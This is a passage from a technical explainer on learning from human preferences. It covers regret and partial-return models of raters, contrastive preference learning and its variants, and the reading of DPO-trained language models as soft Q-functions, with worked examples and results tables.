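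Raters may instead follow fixed rules, such as rejecting any segment in which the van touches a sheep. Their choices would then reflect neither total reward nor distance from optimal behaviour, and a network fitted to those choices would learn the rule. The evidence for this is indirect. Knox and colleagues expect people to depart from any simple model, including their own. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which annotators who knew they were training a system overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

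### Teaching people to follow a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can change how people compare segments without changing the reward. They used the delivery task again and compared each treated group with a control group. In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these scores. A third group learned to calculate one in the delivery task and then compared segments from a different game. For a fourth group, the researchers changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

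| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one task, test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significant | Small, not significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. In the new game, the untrained control group was also already close to the regret model, and followed it more closely than the people trained in partial return followed the partial return model. This supports the original finding that regret comes more naturally, although the groups were small and everyone had learned the rewards beforehand.

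In the original task, people trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions fitted to their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to partial return's problems with identifiability. Training people to use regret improved the fitted reward functions.

A version with random outcomes was less conclusive. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to random places. They asked one group a question meant to make them judge decisions, and another group a question meant to make them judge results, including the value of where the van ended up. Neither question significantly shifted people towards its intended model. The question about results, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead shifted them significantly towards regret.

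### Evidence from language tasks

Language-model data is poorly suited to comparing the two preference models. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most preference training for language models treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two. The difference returns when people judge unfinished reasoning or one reply in a longer conversation.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that with what the writer could have done instead. Their training method therefore uses a form of regret, which compares the best value obtainable from the text so far with the value of taking the next step and then continuing with the policy that wrote the text. They report consistent improvements on mathematics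 benchmarks and on human preference data. This is only indirect evidence about people, because a training loss can work well for reasons unrelated to how raters judge.

They also point out that many labels for intermediate steps in mathematics come from software rather than people. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label records how often the model reaches the right answer. Such a label measures expected future success, so treating it as an immediate reward is a mistake regardless of how people judge behaviour.

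### Using an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, but engineers fit a reward model on the assumption that they judge by partial return, the fitted network approximates the optimal advantage. The engineers would then treat its output as a reward and train a policy to maximise the sum of that output.

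This mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best action in every state scores zero and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total is zero, and only optimal behaviour achieves it. The mistake even makes learning easier, because each score already shows whether an action is the best one. In simulated grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the fitted advantages than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice.

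The scores used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT can also be interpreted as advantages, which measure how close a reply is to optimal, instead of as rewards. The training scores each reply and ignores the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply affects what comes later. If the score is an advantage, it already takes later turns into account, so choosing the reply with the highest score would be correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from the training's success which one is right.

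The mistake matters when the fitted scores are too high or too low overall. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Adding 1.5 to both makes the scores 1.5 and −0.5 without changing any comparison between segments of equal length. The robot can then earn 1 point each time it steps away and back, so a policy that maximises the total never reaches the goal. A policy that takes the action with the higher score still goes straight to the goal. Scores that are too low can make a policy that maximises the total end a task it should continue.

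Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs. They predicted that the better choice would depend on whether the agent could earn a positive total by looping and whether the optimal policy ends the task. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction was correct in 73 of them. Adding steps after the end of the task to finished segments brought the best score in each state closer to zero but did not remove the error.

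Inverse preference learning could have the same problem if people judge by regret. Its penalty centres the implied rewards on zero, but true advantages average below zero whenever the recordings contain mistakes. Centring the advantages would give the best actions a positive reward, which could make it worthwhile to prolong a task that can end early.

Contrastive preference learning could make the opposite mistake. It assumes regret and trains a policy directly on the comparisons, so it treats the raters' preferences as reflecting advantage. If they actually judged by partial return, the policy would favour immediate reward and neglect what follows. In the robot example, the robot loses 1 point per step, so the policy would learn nothing about which way to walk from segments that stop short of the goal.

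## How does contrastive preference learning train a policy directly?

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains one network, the policy, by classifying which segment in a pair people prefer. Hejna and colleagues start from the regret model and note that an optimal policy's advantages can be read from its log-probabilities. If people judge by advantage, their comparisons can therefore train the policy directly.

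### From regret to a loss

Under the regret model, the probability that a person prefers one segment to another is

σ(Σ₊ γ^t A\*(s_t,a_t) − Σ₋ γ^t A\*(s_t,a_t)),

where A\* is the optimal advantage, Σ₊ runs over the steps of the first segment and Σ₋ over those of the second. Hejna and colleagues replace the penalty for departing from a reference policy with an entropy bonus of strength α, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The reference policy then drops out of the formula for the advantage:

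A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s).

Putting this into the regret model, with the policy network π_θ in place of the unknown π\*, gives the loss for a pair in which the person chose the first segment:

−log σ(α Σ₊ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − α Σ₋ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)).

The policy network computes every log-probability. Because an advantage already accounts for future reward, CPL needs no Q-function, value function or reinforcement learning. It relies instead on raters to take the future into account.

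In the robot example, say the policy steps towards the goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, the predicted odds are the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives the two segments. Two steps towards the goal have probability 0.81 and two steps away have probability 0.01, so the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first segment, which is a predicted preference of 98.8%. With α = 0.1, the same policy predicts a preference of only 61%. A smaller α therefore requires a more deterministic policy to fit the same choices.

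If both segments are one step long and start in the same state, adding the reference policy back into the loss gives the DPO loss. With longer segments, it gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues tested as a variant.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

A policy network meets by construction a constraint that a network trained to output advantages, with a policy extracted later, would also have to satisfy. Because exp(A\*(s,a)/α) is the probability of an action under the optimal policy, its values must sum to one over the actions in every state. An unrestricted network would violate this constraint, and enforcing it over a robot's continuous actions is intractable.

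The converse also holds: any policy π gives the optimal advantages of some reward. Choose the reward r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). A different policy π′ then earns, on average at each step,

α log π(a|s) − α log π′(a|s) = −α KL(π′ ‖ π),

including its entropy bonus. This is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π′ = π. So π is optimal, every state has a soft value of zero, and α log π is the advantage. Hejna and colleagues call such an advantage function consistent. The guarantee is modest, because it applies to every policy, including an untrained one. It ensures that some reward fits the policy, but the rater may want something else.

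Normalisation also rules out the constant shift that made a penalty on the implied rewards necessary in inverse preference learning. Adding 0.1 to every log-probability would multiply every probability by 1.105, so the probabilities would no longer sum to one.

The paper's main theorem is that CPL recovers the rater's optimal policy, given unlimited comparisons, a flexible enough network and raters who follow the regret model with Bradley-Terry noise. This works because, when two segments differ only in their last action, matching how often raters prefer each one fixes the difference between the two actions' advantages. Comparing every pair of actions this way determines the advantages in each state up to a constant, which normalisation then fixes.

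### Actions that nobody compared

Real datasets cover few of the possible actions. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which people compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these comparisons perfectly. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so a policy that gives 10%, 10% and 80% fits equally well, even though it usually chooses an action that nobody has judged.

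Normalisation prevents all the action probabilities from rising together, but the recorded actions can still all become less likely while an unseen action becomes more likely. There are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons, so many policies reach the same loss.

With continuous actions the policy can also run away from the data. In their main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues computed log π(a|s) as minus the squared distance between the recorded action and the policy's output. Suppose that in some state the chosen segment took action 1 and the rejected segment took action 0. A policy that outputs μ then gets a score difference of

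μ² − (μ − 1)² = 2μ − 1.

The difference is 1 if the policy copies the chosen action and 19 if it outputs 10, so the loss keeps falling as the policy moves past the chosen action.

### The bias regulariser

To keep the policy near the recorded actions, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. They adapted this from DPPO, a 2023 method by An and co-authors that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) groups with CPL among those that optimise policies without an explicit reward model. The loss becomes

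−log σ(α Σ₊ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − λα Σ₋ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)).

Suppose α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the main settings for the robot tasks, and the summed log-probabilities are −2 for the chosen segment and −5 for the rejected one. Suppose the policy then makes both segments more likely, raising each sum by 1.

| | Chosen sum | Rejected sum | Plain loss | Biased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2 | −5 | 0.554 | 0.668 |
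| After | −1 | −4 | 0.554 | 0.644 |

The plain loss applies −log σ to 0.1 × (−2 + 5) = 0.3, and this input is still 0.3 after the change. In the biased loss, the input rises from 0.1 × (−2 + 2.5) = 0.05 to 0.1 × (−1 + 2) = 0.1, so the loss falls. So if two policies have the same plain loss, the biased loss is lower for the one that makes the recorded behaviour more likely.

In the overshooting example, λ = 0.5 makes the loss lowest at μ = 2, so the mean still overshoots the chosen action but no longer grows without limit. In a state that only rejected segments visit, λ weakens the push away from the recorded action but doesn't stop it. The convergence theorem covers only the plain loss, without λ.

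Before training on comparisons, the researchers trained the policy to imitate all the recorded segments, including the rejected ones. This pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Six robot tasks with synthetic labels

The main experiments used six MetaWorld tasks. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes from mediocre policies, which succeeded in 16% to 60% of attempts, and cut 64-step segments from them. They compared all pairs among 2,500 segments for the dense datasets and made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments for the sparse ones, using each segment once. The policy received either a compact description of the state or 64-by-64-pixel images.

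The preference labels for these segments came from an expert policy rather than from people. The researchers trained this policy to 100% success with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used its value estimates to compute each segment's regret. The labels therefore follow the assumption on which CPL rests. Regret was still hard to estimate accurately. Methods that are equivalent in theory gave different results, and the researchers chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. They also altered the tasks to make the goal visible and trained the expert on the same recordings it would later be used to label.

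Each cell gives the success rate in per cent of a reward model followed by IQL, then that of CPL.

| Task | State, dense | State, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 70.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Button Press | 16.2 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door Open | 69.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
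| Drawer Open | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
| Plate Slide | 49.6 / 61.1 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
| Sweep Into | 60.6 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 72.0 |

Averaged over the six tasks, CPL beats the baseline by 10 points with dense comparisons of states and by 5 with sparse ones. With images, the lead shrinks to 3 points for dense comparisons and less than 1 for sparse ones. Data augmentation, which works on images but not on state descriptions, seems to have improved the baseline's value estimates. These figures assume ideal early stopping, as in the MetaWorld tests of inverse preference learning.

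Imitating only the chosen segments averaged 51% from states, compared with 67% and 68% for CPL, so the rejected segments carried useful information. PPO averaged 60% even though it collected 3.84 million extra simulator steps, and the researchers found it very sensitive to the strength of its penalty.

CPL's savings in computation are easier to establish. When learning from images, CPL has 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours on one graphics card, while the baseline has 9.6 million parameters across four networks and took 16.5 hours. Memory use is a weaker point for CPL because computing its loss requires every step of both segments at once.

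CPL usually improved as the number of comparisons per segment rose, while the baseline sometimes got worse. On Door Open, the training loss of the baseline's reward model was near zero with two comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with sixteen. Hejna and colleagues tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings fixed, so CPL's advantage on dense data may be partly because the reward model needed retuning.

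With these labels, the baseline incorrectly uses an advantage as a reward. This does no harm when the advantage is exact, so in principle the labels suit both methods. We can't tell from these labels how CPL performs when people judge in some other way.

### Comparisons made by people

Hejna and colleagues used the same human comparisons on the D4RL hopper and walker tasks that were used to test inverse preference learning. The Preference Transformer in the table first fits a reward model that accounts for earlier steps, then runs IQL.

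| Dataset | Reward model, then IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL did best on hopper medium-expert and badly on walker medium-replay, where it scored 48.3 compared with 76.6 for the Preference Transformer. The researchers suspect that the labels for that dataset don't follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. They did not test this explanation.

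Two details weaken the favourable results. The first column comes from runs without data augmentation. With augmentation, Hejna and Sadigh had earlier reported 103.0 on hopper medium-expert and 109.1 on walker medium-expert for the same kind of baseline, which removes most of CPL's lead on those datasets. Also, instead of training CPL directly on the 100 or 500 human choices, the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. That network takes in whole segments and doesn't score single actions, but it is still a separately trained preference model, so CPL loses part of the simplicity that motivates it when human labels are this few.

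### Who produced the behaviour?

An optimal advantage is calculated as if the best possible behaviour followed each action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that recordings often come from policies that go on to make mistakes. If a skilled policy does well from some state and a clumsy one does badly from the same state, and the dataset doesn't record which was acting, training can treat the difference in skill as luck.

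Their method, PPL, scores a step by Q^π(s,a) − V\*(s), where π is the policy that produced the segment and Q^π assumes that π keeps acting. They prove that this score equals

α log π\*(a|s) − α D,

where D is the expected, discounted sum of the divergences KL(π ‖ π\*) in later states. The first term is CPL's. The second lowers the score of actions whose author strays from optimal behaviour afterwards. In practice PPL estimates D from the next few steps of the same segment, and with no steps of look-ahead its loss reduces to CPL's. When nobody knows which policy made a recording, PPL assumes one that always takes exactly the recorded actions.

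Cho and colleagues tested the methods on the same six MetaWorld tasks, again with synthetic regret labels. One set of recordings came from policies of similar skill, and the other mixed policies with 20% and 50% success rates. The table shows each method's success rate, averaged over the tasks.

| Recordings and comparisons | Imitate chosen segments | Reward model, then IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
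| Similar skill, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Similar skill, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed skill, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed skill, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

CPL scored below the reward-model baseline in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and below plain imitation of the chosen segments in 21. This nearly reverses the original result. Cho and colleagues did not train their expert on the recordings before it labelled them, and they warn that this may have made their labels noisier. All four methods used the same labels, so CPL may depend more on accurate regret than a reward model does. Their implementation of CPL could be faulty, but this is less likely than usual because Hejna shared implementation details with them.

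PPL beat the reward-model baseline in 14 of the 24 combinations, with about 6% as many parameters. That is a good result for such a small system, though weaker than the paper's claim that PPL consistently outperforms the other methods. Assuming that each recording came from a policy with no randomness reduced performance only slightly when skill was similar across recordings, but much more when it was mixed.

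Kim and colleagues build on PPL in their regret-based method for language models. They note that the original motive, to avoid confusing luck with skill, does not apply to text because its transitions are not random. They keep the term for later deviations because it helps when judging unfinished reasoning.

### Safety labels and newer robot policies

A single preference can mix up how well a robot did its task with how safely it acted. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) collect comparisons of task performance separately from labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, minimises the CPL loss with a reference policy, subject to a constraint based on the safety labels. To predict whether a segment is safe, PreSa adds up β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the segment, subtracts the average of these totals over the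 recordings, and passes the result through the logistic function. The constraint requires the average probability given to the correct label to reach a threshold δ, and a multiplier raises the constraint's weight when the policy violates it. PreSa needs neither a reward model nor a model of safety costs.

Gong and colleagues report detailed results on 17 simulated tasks. PreSa exceeded the cost limit on 3 of them, while a two-stage method with separate reward and cost models exceeded it on 12. PreSa's greater safety came with lower reward. On four tasks in which simulated balls and drones run or circle, its average reward was 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the two-stage method, whose policies were mostly unsafe. The synthetic preferences ranked segments by total reward, not regret. Gong and colleagues argue that both lead to the same optimal policy, but they can rank a given pair of segments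 differently.

They also collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks. PreSa drove safely 85% of the time, CPL 77% when trained on people's overall preferences, and the two-stage method 63%. With 10 drives per method across three seeds, the gap between PreSa and CPL could easily be due to chance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also uses CPL to learn safe behaviour.

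*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses CPL to train robot policies on comparisons made by a model that interprets images and text, rather than by people.

Many recent robot policies generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, which makes log π(a|s) hard to compute. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) therefore replaces log π(a|s) in the CPL loss with the policy's error in removing noise from recorded actions. To save memory, it evaluates the loss only on blocks of actions that don't overlap. On a simulated task of putting two groceries into a basket, success rose from 18% for the pretrained policy to 65%, compared with 37% for imitating filtered recordings. On a task with a stove and a coffee pot, success rose from 80% to 87%.

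## In what sense is a DPO-trained language model a soft Q-function?

Contrastive preference learning assumes that raters judge by regret. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models with almost the same loss but doesn't need that assumption, because it compares only complete answers to the same prompt. The original derivation of the DPO loss, from 2023, treats a whole answer as one action, while a derivation from 2024 treats each token as an action. Both give the same loss, so the training code doesn't change. But in the token-level derivation, each token's log-ratio is an optimal advantage, and the trained network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, are Q-values.

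### Deriving the loss for whole answers

In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual penalised objective, E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). With a whole answer y as the only action, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Researchers already knew this formula, but Z(x) makes it hard to use because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by solving for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

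r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term, β log Z(x), is the soft value of the prompt, V(start). It is the same for every answer to that prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term drops out. Putting the network π_θ in place of the unknown π\* gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

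Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference policy. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's step is weighted by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer would be preferred. At the start of training, the network equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

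The two-token example is small enough that we can compute Z directly. The reference policy gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25, β is 1, and the rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB. So Z = ¼(e² + e⁰ + e¹ + e¹) = 3.456, and its logarithm is 1.240, the same V(start) we found earlier by working backwards from the last token. The best policy writes AA with probability 0.25 × e²/3.456, or 53%. Multiplying the two token probabilities, 0.607 and 0.881, gives the same figure.

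### Deriving it token by token

When a whole answer is a single action, its Q-value is its reward. A token's Q-value also includes the value of what can follow it. The original derivation treats the whole answer as one action, so it does not interpret individual tokens, even though standard reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates values token by token.

To fill this gap, Rafailov and colleagues start their 2024 paper, *From r to Q*, from the soft Bellman equation. For the token a_t that follows the text s_t, it reads

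r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) + β log(π\*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)).

Now add this up over an answer of T tokens. The value of each intermediate text appears once with a minus sign, at the token that completes that text, and once with a plus sign, at the token that follows it. These terms cancel and leave

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) − V(s_T) + Σ_t β log(π\*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)).

No reward follows a finished answer, so V(s_T) = 0. Both answers share the same prompt, so its value, V(s_0), cancels in the comparison. Only the two sums of log-ratios remain, and each equals the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the result is again the DPO loss.

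This derivation allows a reward at any token, while the original gives each answer a single score. The original can already handle token-by-token rewards if their total is used as the answer's score, and it then gives the same policy. The new derivation adds information about the separate terms in that sum.

### Why a token without reward gets a score

In the two-token example, the opening A has a log-ratio of 0.194 although its own reward is zero. The soft Bellman equation explains why.

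If a token earns no reward, the equation reduces to

β log(π\*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

A token's score is the change in value it causes. Before the first token, the best achievable penalised return is 1.240. After an opening A it is 1.434, a gain of 0.194, and after an opening B it is 1, a loss of 0.240. A second A then raises the value from 1.434 to the actual reward of 2, a gain of 0.566. After an opening B, both continuations score zero because the reward is 1 whichever token comes next.

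If all the reward comes at the end, the running total of log-ratios shows how much the value has changed since the prompt. This holds for the exact optimal policy. Whether a model trained on real comparisons has useful token scores is an empirical question.

### The representation theorem

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent any token-level reward, up to differences that do not affect comparisons between answers. Given any token-level reward, any β above zero and a reference policy π_ref, there is a policy π for which the reward β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) predicts the same preferences between complete answers and has the same optimal policy as the original reward. The result also covers rankings of more than two answers.

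The proof uses potential-based shaping, with V as the potential, to turn the reward into the log-ratio without changing the optimal policy or the preferences between complete answers to the same prompt.

The table shows three reward functions for the two-token example that are indistinguishable if we only compare complete answers. In the middle column, one point has moved from the end of the answer to the opening A.

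| Token or answer | Reward only at the end | One point moved to the opening A | DPO log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0 | 1 | 0.194 |
| Opening B | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |
| A after A | 2 | 1 | 0.566 |
| B after A | 0 | −1 | −1.434 |
| A or B after B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for AA | 2 | 2 | 0.760 |
| Total for AB | 0 | 0 | −1.240 |
| Total for BA or BB | 1 | 1 | −0.240 |

The gaps between the totals are the same in every column, and all three rewards have the same optimal policy.

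The 2023 paper has a similar theorem for whole answers. Two rewards are equivalent in that theorem if their difference depends only on the prompt, and the log-ratio form selects the equivalent reward that gives the prompt a soft value of zero. In the token-level version, the log-ratio form selects the reward that gives every unfinished text a soft value of zero.

Unlimited comparisons would determine the policy, even though they cannot show how a rater would have divided the reward among the tokens. The preference probabilities fix the ratio between the policy's probabilities for any two answers, and only one policy fits those ratios because its probabilities must sum to one.

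### Where the theorem applies

The theorem requires comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose instead that someone compares an answer to an easy question (soft value 5) with an answer to a hard one (soft value 1). The difference in total reward then includes 4 points that come from the questions, and the log-ratios leave out those points.

The answers must also be complete. If people compare half-written answers, V(s_T) is no longer zero and usually differs between the two.

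Finally, transitions must be deterministic, as they are when a model only appends tokens to a text. When the next state is partly random, the Bellman equation contains the expected value of the next state, but the recorded answer contains the state that occurred, so the two no longer cancel. Suppose a model searches the web, and the search is equally likely to return a helpful page, with a value of 3, or a useless page, with a value of 1. The expected value is 2, so a run that gets the helpful page has a total reward 1 higher than V(start) plus its log-ratios, and a run that gets the useless page has a total 1 lower. If people prefer the run with the helpful page, DPO training can fit that preference only by making that run's tokens more likely. Averaging over many comparisons may reduce this effect, but the theorem no longer guarantees the right policy.

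Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO could train conversational models and web-browsing agents on complete recordings of their behaviour. But their proof doesn't cover these cases, because a model's own text does not determine what a user replies or what a website returns.

It does extend to image generators that start from random noise and remove it in steps. There the state consists of the prompt, the current noisy image and the number of steps left, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy samples that image at random, but the next state is then certain. Rafailov and colleagues also sketch a system in which a language model rewrites a user's request and an image generator draws the result. People would compare only the images, and a single loss would train both models.

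### Logits as Q-values

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If we write l(s,a) for the logit and divide it by β, the probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(l(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(l(s,b)/β),

where b runs over the vocabulary. This has the same form as a soft optimal policy, exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), with the logit as the Q-value and V(s) = β log Σ_b exp(l(s,b)/β). Rafailov and colleagues therefore read the logits as optimal Q-values.

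Their Q-function includes a term that the definition used so far leaves out, the reference policy's part of the penalty on the current token:

Q_logit(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

The soft value V(s) is the same under both definitions, because the reference probabilities only move from outside the exponential to inside it. To get Q(s,a), we subtract β log π_ref(a|s) from the logit.

In practice, models usually convert their raw logits into probabilities without dividing by β, so we have to multiply the raw logits by β first. Writing z for the raw logits of the trained model and z_ref for those of the reference model, we get

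Q(s,a) = β [z(s,a) − z_ref(s,a)] + c(s),

where c(s) is a number that depends on the text so far but not on the next token. The Q-values of a DPO-trained model are therefore β times the change that training made to the logits, plus an unknown constant for each text.

The constant matters because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-token example, the Q-values after an opening A are 2 for another A and 0 for B. Adding the logarithm of the reference probability, −0.693, gives logits of 1.307 and −0.693. If we add 10 to both logits, they become 11.307 and 9.307, and the probability of a second A is still 0.881. But if we read the new logits as Q-values, the value of the text after the opening A is 11.434 instead of 1.434. The opening A would then have a reward of −10, and the final tokens would have rewards of 12 and 10, so the totals for AA and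 AB would still be 2 and 0. This is potential-based shaping again, and Rafailov and colleagues identify the free constant in the logits with the potential.

The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every next-token logit for a given text. The loss therefore determines the differences between those logits but not their overall level, so we can't learn how promising a half-written answer is by computing β log Σ_b exp(l(s,b)/β) from them. If all the reward comes at the end, the running total of log-ratios gives the change in value since the prompt, but V(start) remains unknown.

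Once we fix the constants, optimal Q-values and rewards determine each other. We can recover the rewards from the Q-values by rearranging the Bellman equation. For the other direction, Rafailov and colleagues suppose that two different rewards have the same optimal Q-values, and work backwards from the end of an answer until they reach a token where the rewards differ. The rewards after that token are identical, so the value of the next state is too. The Q-values at that token must then differ by the same amount as the rewards, which contradicts the assumption. The proof relies on a text never returning to an earlier state, which holds because every token makes it longer.

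Inverse preference learning needed a discount factor below 1 and a fixed policy for its one-to-one match. The token-level result needs neither, because V(s) can be calculated exactly from the Q-values with a sum over the vocabulary. For a robot with continuous actions, that sum becomes an integral, which can't be calculated exactly.

The same algebra connects DPO to methods that search for good continuations with a reward and a value function. Suppose we score a partial continuation by its rewards, plus β times its log-probability under the reference policy, plus the soft value of the text it leads to. By the soft Bellman equation, this score equals V(start) plus β times the continuation's log-probability under the optimal policy. The highest-scoring continuation is therefore the most likely one under that policy, and we can search for it without a separate value network.

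### Every language model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues also claim that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is correct, because the Bellman equation turns any set of Q-values into a reward, but it is much weaker than the representation theorem. It holds even for an untrained network with random logits, and for a model that gives the same answer to every question. They acknowledge that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well behaved. In contrastive preference learning, every policy is consistent in the same sense.

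The implicit reward also depends on the reference policy. Any model has a log-ratio of zero for every token when it serves as its own reference. If the reference is an earlier version of the model, the reward reflects all the changes made since then, whether or not they came from training on preferences. For a fixed model and reference, the reward is proportional to β.

The representation theorem starts from the rater's reward and shows that some policy matches it. Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore doesn't exclude any preferences that a token-level reward model could fit. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network trained on a limited set of comparisons will find the matching policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to those of the true reward, and they leave open whether DPO or a separate reward model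 performs better.

Ordinary Q-learning keeps the reward fixed and improves its Q-value estimates until they satisfy the Bellman equation. A DPO model satisfies that equation throughout training, because its policy is always optimal for its current implicit reward, and training changes that reward. So Rafailov and colleagues don't expect the implied Q-values to rise steadily, as they would in an algorithm that improves a policy step by step, and even the probability of the chosen answers can fall.

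### What happens to the values at the two ends

Inverse preference learning, contrastive preference learning and DPO can all start from the same equation. For a segment that begins in state s_0 and ends in state s_k, with deterministic transitions and no discounting,

partial return = V(s_0) − V(s_k) + sum of the optimal advantages.

A policy gives the advantages but not the two values, and the three methods deal with those values in different ways.

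| Method | What it does about V(s_0) and V(s_k) | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse preference learning | Estimates them | A value function that improves along with the Q-function |
| Contrastive preference learning | Assumes that raters judge by the advantages alone | Raters who take the future into account |
| DPO | Uses data in which they cancel or vanish | Complete answers to the same prompt |

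In the two-token example, suppose people compare only the openings A and B. Neither opening earns any reward, so raters who judge by partial return choose each half the time. Inverse preference learning can fit these labels with the correct Q-values. It gives A a reward of 1.434 − 1.434 = 0 and B a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so it predicts an even split. The DPO loss has no value terms, so it would fit the same labels by making the two openings equally likely, although the best policy starts with A 61% of the time.

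Raters who judge by regret would instead choose the opening A with probability σ(0.194 + 0.240) = 0.607. The DPO loss would then lead to the correct policy, by the argument used in contrastive preference learning. Hejna and colleagues assume regret to derive the multi-step DPO loss for any segments, while Rafailov and colleagues assume partial return to derive it for complete answers. For complete answers to the same prompt, it doesn't matter which assumption is true.

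The choice matters again when developers apply the loss to parts of an answer. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score every sentence of the chosen and rejected answers for qualities such as correctness and clarity. They paired the best sentences of the chosen answer with the worst of the rejected one and applied a DPO loss to each pair, multiplying each sentence's log-ratios by its score. To support this method, they cited the interpretation of log-ratios as optimal advantages.

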